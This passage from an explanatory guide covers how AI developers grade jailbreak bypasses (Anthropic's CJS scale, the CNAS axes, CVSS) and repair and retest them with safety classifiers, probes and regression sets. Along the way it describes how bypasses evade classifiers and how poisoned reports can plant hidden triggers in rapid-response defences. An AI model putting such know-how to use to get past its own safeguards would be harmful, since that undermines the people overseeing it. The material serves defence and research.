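Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical bypass that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. Two versions of the example are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw at the time. The bypass therefore gives attackers something they could not otherwise have had, and it receives a higher grade. In another version, a bypass gets a present-day model to do the same thing, but Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the grader stops at CJS-0.

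Software security grades severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, received the maximum of 10.0, according to Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* That score doesn't fall over time, and a server that still runs the old version of Log4j is as vulnerable as it was in 2021. FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains CVSS, says in its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, that the base metrics describe qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users.

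CVSS grades the flaw in Log4j, while CJS grades the bypass that helps someone find it, so the 10.0 and the CJS-0 are compatible. But the example shows that a CJS level means little without a date. Anthropic's text doesn't specify how often a developer should regrade an unfixed bypass, or whether the floor from an earlier assessment still applies when the baseline has moved. The Log4Shell example suggests that a new assessment starts afresh.

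### How the Center for a New American Security would grade a bypass

A week before Anthropic published its scale, CNAS proposed four axes for officials deciding how the US government should respond to a bypass. The axes apply in any field, and CNAS attaches no numbers to them.

- **Universality** runs from a single prompt, through many prompts in one field, to many prompts in several fields.
- **Depth** runs from a single exchange, through a longer conversation, to long tasks that an AI agent carries out by itself.
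- **Unlocks** is the danger of the content, which CNAS judges separately from the bypass's reach.
- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce the bypass, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

CNAS wants stronger responses to higher risks. Measures applied to the model range from patching the bypass to correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and shutting off public access. The government could also help defend whatever the bypass threatens, for example by strengthening the systems attackers would probably target.

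| | CJS | CNAS axes | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Bypasses that help with cyberattacks | Bypasses in any field | Software flaws |
| Danger | Capability gain | Unlocks | Base metrics |
| Range of requests | Breadth | Universality | No equivalent |
| Length of task | No separate axis | Depth | No equivalent |
| Spread | Discoverability | Diffusion | No direct equivalent |
| Change over time | Gain and discoverability can change | Unlocks and diffusion can change | Base metrics constant; Threat metrics change |
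| Result | One level, 0 to 4 | Four separate judgements | One score, 0 to 10 |

The difference between the two jailbreak scales is clearest with a weak model. Suppose a developer runs a small, old model, and someone posts a prompt online that gets it to answer almost any prohibited request, in cybersecurity and other fields, even during long tasks. The model is so limited that it helps attackers no more than public tutorials and scanners do.

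| What the grader finds | Under CJS | On the CNAS axes |
|---|---|---|
| The output matches public tools | Capability gain 0; scoring stops | Unlocks at the bottom |
| The prompt works in several fields | Not scored | Universality at the top |
| It works through long agent tasks | Not scored | Depth at the top |
| The prompt is public | Not scored | Diffusion at the top |
| Result | CJS-0 | Three axes high, one low |

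For the next few days, CJS-0 is the more useful grade, because nobody has gained a new ability to attack anything. But the developer may be about to launch a much stronger model with the same guardrails. If the prompt works there too, the bypass may resemble Anthropic's own example of a CJS-4. CJS discards this warning, which the CNAS axes preserve. Developers could keep it by scoring all four CJS axes for their own records even when the official grade is zero.

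### What experience with CVSS suggests

CVSS gave software companies a common way to rate severity, but it proved a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision framework, SSVC. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

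CJS also has no axis for whether attackers are already using the bypass, and its three listed reasons for raising a grade don't include this, although the list is open-ended. Developers of hosted models are in an unusually good position to find out, because they can search recent conversations for the same technique. It would be sensible to do that during triage and to treat any malicious use as a reason to raise the grade.

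Severity also depends on where a model is deployed. Resilient Cyber compares a bypass of a customer-service chatbot with the same bypass of a model that has independent access to a company's live systems. The second could do far more damage. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one question the NCSC and AISI left open is how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use. CVSS has metrics for adjusting a score to each user's environment, and companies that deploy a model could adjust a bypass's grade in a similar way. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never made these adjustments for CVSS.

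### Developers as their own graders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to developers grading the failures of their own guardrails. A developer with a reputation to protect has a reason to understate how serious a successful bypass is, and one company may give its top severity grade to a bypass that another finds barely interesting. They say even FAR.AI, with its many contacts at developers, finds that companies listen but dispute severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

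Developers have an incentive to grade severity too low, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't count how often they do. Finders have an incentive to exaggerate, especially if a higher grade brings more money or attention, so some disputes over severity would arise even if developers graded honestly. The developer also has the best evidence, including the conversation logs and the model without its guardrails. These are good reasons for the developer to assign the first grade, but they don't justify making that grade final.

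A published scale gives the finder something specific to argue about. The CJS floor also prevents a manager from lowering the level after the scores are in. But the developer still chooses the score on each axis, so anyone who wanted a low grade could get it by choosing low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting finders appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign the decision, and the case would count in published statistics. Developers could also send a random sample of closed reports to outside experts and publish how often the experts' grades differ from their own, which would provide the evidence this dispute lacks.

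Developers have some reason to hide the rubrics in the biological bounties, since a detailed marking scheme for a weapons question might show an attacker which steps matter most. But they can publish what each level means while keeping the questions and model answers secret. An attacker learns nothing useful from a definition such as "a trained biologist would save months". Barton-Cooper and Gleave want enough detail for a domain expert to tell whether a submission qualifies, and suggest drawing on existing standards such as BioTIER.

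CJS would not work for biology without changes. In cybersecurity, a grader can run public scanners and see what they find, but nobody can safely test a pathogen recipe to compare it with the published literature. CJS also gives its top score for help to experts, while much of the worry about biological weapons concerns people with little training, so a biological scale would need a separate judgement for each group.

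### Gain over what?

Capability gain depends on the baseline, so a developer that wants a low score can choose a baseline that assumes attackers can already do a lot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, acknowledges part of this problem in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), saying that what is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. A baseline that changes over time is defensible for deciding how to respond to one bypass, because if free tools already do the same thing, emergency measures against one model would inconvenience its users and barely slow an attacker.

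A baseline made up of other companies' models is more troubling. If three developers' models all give the same dangerous help, but only after a bypass, each developer could point to the other two and score the capability gain as zero. All three bypasses would then be CJS-0, although fixing all three would put the help out of reach. Anthropic's text refers to "publicly deployed resources" and widely available models but doesn't specify whether a model that needs its own bypass counts. In most cases, such a model shouldn't count. The baseline should include what people can get from a model as it normally behaves, and from downloaded models that no developer can withdraw.

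A severity grade should include its date, the tools and models used for comparison, and the kind of attacker the grader had in mind. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), similarly recommends that model evaluators disclose the limitations of their results and not present a score as a complete measure of real-world risk.

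### Severe dangers inside a modest sum

Adding the scores can also hide a high score on the axis that matters. For example, a bypass might produce an expert-level exploit with severe consequences, but only for a single vulnerability, after a great deal of skilled work, and by a method its finder has kept secret. It could score 4, 0, 0 and 0. A second bypass that gives slight help with a few tasks, takes moderate effort and is moderately hard to find scores 1 on every axis. Both totals are 4, so both bypasses get the same provisional level wherever Anthropic sets the thresholds.

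The scoring formula from Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, can rank a harmless bypass above a dangerous one. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of 10, with a weight of 25% on the share of vendors affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on the range of subjects and 30% on the danger of the output. If six vendors and fifteen models are tested, a bypass that works on everything but yields only harmless output would score 7.0, while one that yields the most dangerous output possible, but on one model and one subject, would score about 3.5. 0DIN designed the formula to rank techniques, and it is a reasonable measure of how widely a technique works, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of danger.

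CJS's stopping rule avoids the 7.0 for harmless output, and the developer can correct the narrow but severe case by raising its level. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level describes almost exactly that case. But raising the level is discretionary, and the person who decides works for the company whose guardrail failed. A fixed rule that any bypass with the top score for capability gain is rated at least High would be more reliable. Publishing the four scores beside the level would also help readers distinguish the two bypasses whose scores sum to 4.

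### Who should own the scale

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and would prefer one from a body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 when the article appeared and covers poisoned training data and misbehaving agents as well as bypasses. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the two efforts could merge.

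Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want other developers to join in work on both cyber bypasses and other catastrophic risks. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft and asked for criticism. Until the scale is final, a finder who receives a CJS level should ask which version the developer used and how the bypass scored on each axis.

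## Turning a reproduced bypass into a better defence

After reproducing and grading a bypass, a developer usually repairs a safety classifier first and the main model much later, if at all. A classifier is fairly small and separate from the main model, so the developer can retrain and replace it without changing the model customers use. To build the training data, the developer uses a language model to turn the reported example into many variants, then adds harmless requests that resemble them. Blocking the reported technique is then fairly easy, but it is harder to avoid also blocking students, doctors and programmers who ask about the same subjects.

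### Buying time

Even a fast repair leaves the bypass working for hours or days. In the meantime, the developer can close the accounts of people misusing it, which helps when few people know the technique but does little once it is public. The developer can also add a temporary filter for text that resembles the reported prompt, or lower the score above which the existing classifier blocks a request. A lower threshold stops more bypasses but also blocks more harmless requests.

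Temporary filters work surprisingly well. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write text-matching patterns from a single example of each attack, and the patterns cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 15. They did much worse when the attacks changed form. A filter like this is reasonable for a couple of days, but the developer still needs to fix the underlying weakness.

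A defence can be too strict. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Anthropic prototype that prioritised robustness and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. No company could run a public service that way for long, but a company might accept a smaller increase in refusals for a few days, or only in the product where the bypass works.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists what the company considers when choosing how to respond to a bypass: whether it is public, how universal it is, how good the resulting answers are, what each remedy would require, and how each remedy would affect legitimate users. In June 2026 Anthropic added that it would start preliminary measures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it had confirmed their severity, but it didn't specify the measures. It also said it was creating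 a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock.

### From one example to a training set

Suppose Example Labs, the invented developer from the specimen report, wants to block the reworded request that makes Finch 2 reveal crossword answers. The report contains one wording and five clues. A classifier trained on those alone might recognise the finder's wording but miss others, so Example Labs needs variants with different wordings, clues and newspapers.

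Peng and colleagues call the generation of such variants "jailbreak proliferation". They showed a language model a successful example, had it summarise the strategy, and then had it write a new prompt in the same style for a different prohibited request. They made 1,000 attempts for each attack strategy. Attacks got past their best defence about 12% of the time without variants, and about 1.3% of the time with the variants from all 1,000 attempts. Using a more capable model to generate the variants helped less. Going from the weakest to the strongest model they tried cut the attack success rate by about 40%, and the improvement wasn't steady.

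Each variant needs a label. Some generated prompts lose the technique, and sometimes the language model refuses to write one. Sharma and colleagues used another model to remove such refusals from their synthetic data. The remaining examples can still be ambiguous. Larsen's two automated judges, for example, disagreed on about one response in ten. Having a person read a few hundred of the labels is worthwhile because the classifier will reproduce any mistakes in them.

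The developer also needs harmless requests to train the classifier. Peng and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Ordinary conversations teach a classifier what most traffic looks like, but hardly any of them resemble the bypass. Example Labs should also write harmless requests that do, such as one that uses the reported wording to ask for the answers to last month's crossword, which the newspaper has already printed. Otherwise the classifier may learn to block every request that uses that wording, or every request that mentions crosswords.

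Anthropic ran into a mild version of this problem in 2025. After it trained a classifier on generated variants, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had begun to block more general biology. Anthropic suggested generating more biology text that was advanced but harmless.

### How long each step takes

In that 2025 test, Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to create the new classifier and another hour or two to evaluate it. Putting it into production could add days. Changing the rules behind a classifier takes longer, and one change described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) took several weeks. Retraining the main model is slower still. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), it is so expensive and time-consuming that the refusal training in deployed models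 often lags the latest bypasses by months or more.

| Step | Published speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary measures against the most severe bypasses | Start once Anthropic confirms severity | More harmless requests blocked |
| Create a new classifier from variants | 30–40 minutes | Checking the labels |
| Evaluate it | 1–2 hours | Keeping good test sets |
| Put it into production | Days in some cases | Engineering time |
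| The whole adjustment, with no major change of design | Often 1–10 days | All of the above |
| Rewrite the classifier's rules and retrain | Several weeks | Expert time |
| Build a new kind of defence | Weeks to months | Research |
| Retrain the main model | Months or more behind new bypasses | Computing, and testing the whole model again |

A developer that wants faster repairs would gain more from speeding up triage and deployment than from training classifiers faster, because training is evidently not what causes the delay.

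Whether ten days is fast enough depends on what the bypass lets an attacker do. In May 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal bypasses to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It considered that tolerable because it assumed that someone building a biological weapon would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and a repair would interrupt them. The assumption is much weaker for cyberattacks, where an attacker may want only one good exploit. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was lower against threats that need only a little guidance.

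### What a few examples can do

Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response in November 2024 as an alternative to searching for a defence that nobody could get past. The developer would watch for new bypasses and block each class after seeing a few examples. They tested this with a benchmark built from six published attack strategies and three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, a small Llama 3 model and a small Mistral model). Meta's Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, screened the requests to each model. Each strategy had three sets of attacks, and each set used a different 100 prohibited requests. The first set supplied the examples, the second tested the defence on the same kind of attack, and the third tested it on a variant it hadn't seen.

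They compared five ways to use the examples and their generated variants:

| Method | What the defender does | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the classifier further on the attacks and harmless requests | Best on familiar and unfamiliar variants, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Text patterns | Has a language model write patterns that match the attacks | Strong on familiar variants, much weaker on unfamiliar ones |
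| Embeddings | Trains a simple statistical classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Also much weaker on unfamiliar variants |
| Examples in the prompt | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks each time | Held up better when the attacks changed |
| Protective text | Adds a passage to each user's prompt to neutralise attacks | Sometimes better on unfamiliar variants, but gained little from more data |

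Given one example of each attack strategy, the fine-tuned classifier reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on familiar variants and 93.6% on unfamiliar ones.

The "unfamiliar" attacks in these tests were modified forms of strategies the defence had already seen, so the results give little evidence of how it would handle a wholly new technique. The harmless requests used for training and for measuring refusals both came from WildChat, which probably made the refusal rates look better than they would with requests from other sources. The method also depends on somebody noticing a successful bypass soon after it happens. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system responds may design attacks around it.

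Anthropic's own test, which produced the 30-minute classifier, was more realistic in that it split its prompts by date. Later attempts often differ from earlier ones, so this is harder than a random split. The test used about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. But these people wrote their prompts before the repaired classifier existed, so none of them was trying to get round it.

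Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 bypasses and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They did this partly by simulating how each bypass spread, using votes on a website that collected bypasses. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of bypasses at first and 5.5% nine months later. They retrained it every week on new traffic, using its own predictions as labels. Over the whole period, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed bypasses from 4% to 0.3%, with one harmless request in a thousand blocked. It worked as well as having people label everything.

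That result is encouraging for a vendor with few people to label data, but it depends on bypasses changing gradually. If the detector labels a completely new attack as harmless, the next round of training repeats the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second detector, which tries a suspected bypass on several known harmful questions and checks whether the model answers them. It found some new attacks that the first detector had missed. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, so they suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the classifier automatically.

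Other tests gave similar results. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that treats unfamiliar inputs as possible attacks and learns from them. Existing guardrails blocked as few as 12% of attacks missing from their training, while the adaptive one reached 100% after a median of two updates. On the original test data, it then scored 85% on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard after the same kind of updating. This difference is a good reason to include old examples in each round of training. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports rapid adaptation to a new attack from at most 50 examples, in models that accept images as well as text, though the test set had only 100 examples.

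A few examples seem to be enough to block a bypass and its close variants. There is much less evidence that they stop a determined person who changes the technique once it stops working.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Rapid response adds data to an existing classifier. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in January 2025, start from a constitution, a written list of rules about what to allow and what to block. Under the rules on chemical weapons, for instance, explaining high-school chemistry is harmless and acquiring restricted chemicals is harmful.

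A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known bypass techniques. Another automated process generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text collected from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

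Sharma and colleagues used this data to train one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the answer. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. If its score passes the threshold, the answer stops there, even mid-sentence. More training data and a wider range of transformations both generally made the classifiers better at catching attacks.

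A developer can respond to a new bypass by changing either the data or the rules. If the rules already prohibit the content and the technique only disguises the request, as in the Finch 2 bypass, the developer can add the technique to the transformations and generate new examples. But if somebody got answers to the newspaper's prize sudoku, and the rules mentioned only crosswords, more variants of the same prompt wouldn't help much. Example Labs would have to write a new rule and generate examples for it. A report that names the rule the model broke, as the specimen does, makes this decision easier.

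Anthropic's biology update of August 2026 describes a rule change made for the opposite purpose, to block fewer harmless queries. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Some of that drop came from a better classifier and some from a decision to allow more, but Anthropic doesn't say how much came from each. It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and risky professional research.

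### The cheaper design of January 2026

The 2025 design had a weakness that extra data couldn't easily fix. One classifier checked the request and the other checked only the answer, so a disguised answer could look harmless without the request for context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the request. This made bypasses harder to find, but it took about 50% more compute to run.

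They brought the computation back down in two steps. First, they put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small one checks everything and passes anything suspicious to the larger one, so its false alarms use some extra computation but don't block anybody. Second, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer. They estimate that for Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

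In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The combined score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The probe's training also had to deal with the fact that a harmful answer usually begins innocently. Each training conversation has a single label, so if every token counted equally, the probe would learn to be suspicious of ordinary opening sentences. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens and weight the error at position *t* by

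*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ/*τ*),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all positions *s*, and *τ* controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The innocent opening of a harmful answer then counts for very little, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation counts for a lot. This suits a system in which one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

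| Design | Computing cost compared with the older pair | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final design's refusal rate was 0.05%, modestly below the 0.073% the paper reports for the older design and slightly above the rates for the two intermediate designs. The paper's text compares the final rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported a year earlier, but the 0.38% comes from a different system. The reduction in compute is the impressive result, though part of it came from newer models and better engineering.

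According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also has a two-stage system, but its first stage screens for sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's screens for harmful exchanges directly. With either design, the developer has to find out which stage missed a reported bypass, because retraining the second stage doesn't help with requests that never reach it.

A probe reads the internal activations of one model, so Anthropic needs a new probe for each model it protects this way. The stored bypasses, variants and harmless near misses remain useful after any classifier trained on them is replaced, so a developer should maintain them for reuse.

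### What over-blocking costs

For example, a service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day would block 5,000 of them at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If retraining the classifier raised that rate by just 0.05 percentage points, to 0.10%, the service would block 10,000 a day.

Now suppose the service also receives 1,000 bypass attempts a day, and the change raises the share it catches from 95% to 99%. It then stops 40 more bypasses but also 5,000 more harmless requests, or 125 for each extra bypass. That trade-off may be worthwhile if the bypasses give real help with a biological weapon, but it would be unreasonable if they only produce crossword answers. The severity grade from triage should therefore influence the threshold as well as the deadline.

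The average also doesn't show which users are affected. If 1% of the harmless requests concern biology and all the new false positives fall on them, 5% of biology questions are newly blocked, enough for a biology teacher to notice. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals from their chemical-weapons classifier was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole. A developer should measure false positives separately for the subjects closest to the bypass.

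Peng and colleagues set the threshold of their fine-tuned classifier to keep its previous refusal rate. This makes comparisons between defences fair, because a defence could otherwise look better simply by blocking more. Sharma and colleagues first fixed limits on false positives, then searched for the thresholds that caught the most bypasses within them. They allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer WildChat conversations, and 5% on single messages. The second approach is useful because the developer must decide how much over-blocking to accept before seeing how many bypasses a stricter setting would catch.

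When Fortune (2026) asked in June about Fable 5's restrictions on AI development work, an Anthropic spokesperson said that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats. The classifier that Anthropic retrained that month after a single cyber report also flagged routine coding requests more often. Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker model, which makes each false positive less harmful because the user still gets an answer.

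### How retraining goes wrong

A retrained classifier may learn the wording of a bypass and miss the weakness behind it. The pattern filters in the 2024 benchmark failed in roughly this way. The problem is harder to notice when one language model writes all the harmful examples and real people write all the harmless ones. The classifier can then do well in training by recognising the language model's style, and it will also score very well on any test built from the same sources. To guard against this, the developer can have the same model write the near misses too, and keep some human-written bypasses out of training to use as a test.

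Reports can also contain bad data, by accident or on purpose. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker can slip corrupted samples into a rapid-response system. With only 1% of the training data corrupted, the classifier blocked up to 100% of harmless requests with a chosen feature, or missed up to 96% of bypasses that carried a hidden trigger. Overall accuracy might not reveal either problem, since the affected requests could be a tiny share of the test set.

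Vendors can still learn from strangers' reports, but they should treat each report as untrusted input. A vendor can limit how much of the training data comes from any one report and have somebody read a sample of the variants before training. If it also records which report each variant came from, it can remove a bad batch and train again. Automatic retraining on live traffic needs similar care, because anyone with an account can add to that traffic.

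A third problem is that the classifier may improve while the model behind it remains just as likely to comply with harmful requests. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, nearly all the protection came from the classifiers. They tried a large set of automated bypasses on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had refusal training but no classifiers, and 86% succeeded. With classifiers, fewer than 5% did. They also replayed a sample of prompts from human testers, which succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no refusal training, 14% with refusal training, 2% with a request classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. These rates start low because the testers had often heavily altered their questions to get past the classifiers.

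So if a request gets past such a classifier, or the classifier is switched off, the model may well comply. During one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Some vetted customers are also exempt from the classifiers, so fixing only the classifiers won't stop a bypass used from their accounts. Anthropic relies on vetting and monitoring to cover that gap.

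### Changing the model itself

The lasting fix is to add the bypass to the main model's refusal training, so that the model declines even when the classifier misses the request. For a model that people download, this may be the only fix that stays in place, since anyone who runs a copy can leave out the classifier.

Retraining the model for a single report rarely makes sense. It is expensive and can change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, so the developer has to test everything again. It is more practical to repair the classifier now and save the variants and near misses for training the next model. The near misses are important here too, because a model that has learned to refuse too much will do so in every product that uses it.

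It is unclear how much this would help against the hardest bypasses. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work could train models to resist disguised requests and answers, and feed the classifiers' signals directly into how the model writes its answers. Refusal training added only two percentage points of protection in the earlier test, which could mean that it is inherently weak against such attacks or that nobody had yet trained the model on them. Retraining a model on a year's reported bypasses and then testing it without its classifiers would help show which explanation is right.

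### What vendors reveal about the path from report to training

In a May 2025 account of its new safeguards, Anthropic said that it grades bypasses by severity and aims to strengthen its classifiers against them within days to weeks, partly by training on generated variants. It also expected its bounty to supply data for testing how quickly it could repair bypasses. But it didn't say how many reports had led to new training data or how long that typically took. For the June 2026 repair, Anthropic said that it trained a classifier to block the reported behaviour, but not whether the training data included the reported prompts.

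In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes voluntary work with OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, find weaknesses and the companies fix them. The companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. An independent finder who emails a report has no such access, so these arrangements reveal little about what happens to that report.

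Some secrecy is sensible. Sharma and colleagues left details of their training out of the paper to protect the system, and attackers could use a list of the exact variants a classifier has seen to work out what to avoid. Vendors could publish the median time from report to repair, or the share of accepted reports that led to retraining, while giving attackers very little help. Until they do, a finder can ask whether the vendor trained on the reported example or only filtered it, when the new classifier went live, and whether the main model would still comply without that classifier.

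## Testing whether the fix holds

After retraining its classifier, Example Labs needs to check whether the crossword bypass still works on Finch 2. It should send the reported prompt several times, because the prompt sometimes failed before the repair too, so a single refusal proves very little. It should also try variants the classifier hasn't seen, since anyone who wants the answers can reword the prompt, and have people search for new bypasses. The retest should include measuring how many harmless requests the classifier now blocks, and the original reporter should get a chance to check the result.

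### What a retest contains

The tester first reruns the original input, under the original settings, on every product where it worked. In the specimen report, the bypass produced complete answers in 31 of 50 attempts through the API but only 3 of 20 in the app. If the app's true rate was 15%, 20 attempts in a row would fail about 4% of the time even without a fix, so the tester needs more than 20 attempts there. If the old version is still available, running it alongside the new one shows whether the test can still detect the bypass.

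These attempts should go through the whole product, because even a good classifier can't block anything if a deployment error disconnects it. Cunningham and colleagues found during their own testing that infrastructure bugs can act as bypasses, and they recommend end-to-end testing.

The variants should come from people who didn't build the fix, since the builders will tend to think of the variants they trained on. Separating training and test data by author also helps, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 exchanges, all from people whose work had never been used to train a classifier. Sharma and colleagues separated their data by technique, holding back 5,681 bypass attempts that used methods absent from the process that generated variants for training, including some entirely new methods.

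A stored prompt can't adapt to the new defence, so the developer also needs testers who know about the fix and try to get round it. Sharma and colleagues replayed old prompts against an improved classifier, which did better than the version testers had attacked. They warned that this result might not be representative because nobody had targeted the new version. The developer should decide in advance how much searching the testers will do, or it will be tempted to stop while the results look good. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers worked more efficiently when they had sample questions and the marking schemes for them.

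The harmless requests should include both ordinary traffic and near misses on the same subject as the bypass. Testing on ordinary traffic requires a large sample. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant. Today's refusal rates are lower, so even larger samples are needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.10%, a developer would need about 47,000 harmless requests for each version, though fewer if both versions process the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues instead used a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifier scored live traffic without blocking anything.

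A developer should publish the error rates for harmful and harmless requests together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both for the biology training of its models, tested without the separate monitors. The flagship GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers to 94.3% of the most severe prompts, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%, but it avoided wrongly refusing 98.9% of benign prompts, well above GPT-5.5's 91.7%.

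A less favorable outside test, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. The two tests used different prompts, and a response can be safe without being a refusal, so the figures don't contradict each other. Still, the gap between them is a good reason to have someone outside the company write part of the test.

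Finally, the original reporter can rerun the bypass from an ordinary account, with written permission to try again. The reporter knows the technique and may quickly see a small change that revives it. This check also shows when a fix has reached the developer's test system but not its customers. It isn't enough by itself, since one person with one technique can miss others. If the bypass still works, the developer should reopen the old report so that the delay stays on the record.

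### Keeping a regression set

A regression set stores past bypasses and their variants so the developer can rerun them on each new version. Each entry needs the full input, the settings, the rule it broke, the success rate before and after the repair, and its harmless near misses. Example Labs would run the crossword entry whenever it changed the model, the classifier, the blocking threshold or the puzzle assistant's system prompt. It would try each entry several times, as with a new report. Few people should have access to the set, because the attacks in it may also work on other companies' models.

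The regression set is good at catching old mistakes, but a perfect score becomes less informative as the set ages. Attackers move on to other techniques, and an old prompt may fail for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as a change in how the product handles files. OpenAI found that its models' scores on its standard tests for prohibited content had become "relatively saturated", so it added harder tests built from production conversations in which its existing models had not responded well. A regression set also needs new entries from recent reports, though the old ones take little effort to keep and occasionally catch a bypass that has come back.

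The stored prompts stop being a useful test once a classifier has trained on them, because it may score close to 100% on them and still miss the weakness behind them. But real reports are also the best training data. Example Labs can train on the reported prompt and half of its variants, and withhold the other half from the people who build the classifier. Near-identical prompts have to stay on the same side of the split.

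Test data can leak in less obvious ways. When Cunningham and colleagues combined detectors in pairs, they chose the weights that let through the fewest attacks in the test set, then reported scores on that same set. Those scores are therefore somewhat optimistic, though the effect was probably small for their best pair, since equal weights did almost as well. But a developer that adjusts its classifier after every look at the test results is gradually fitting it to the test set. A separate set that it uses only before a release stays useful for longer, and any examples it uses to make a repair should move to the training set.

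### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a retest makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a fix blocks all 300 test attempts, the true bypass rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. (The Wilson interval gives 1.3% because it is two-sided.) At a rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts, which could take one afternoon, has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of succeeding at least once, or about 63%.

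| Attempts with no success | Highest rate still compatible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
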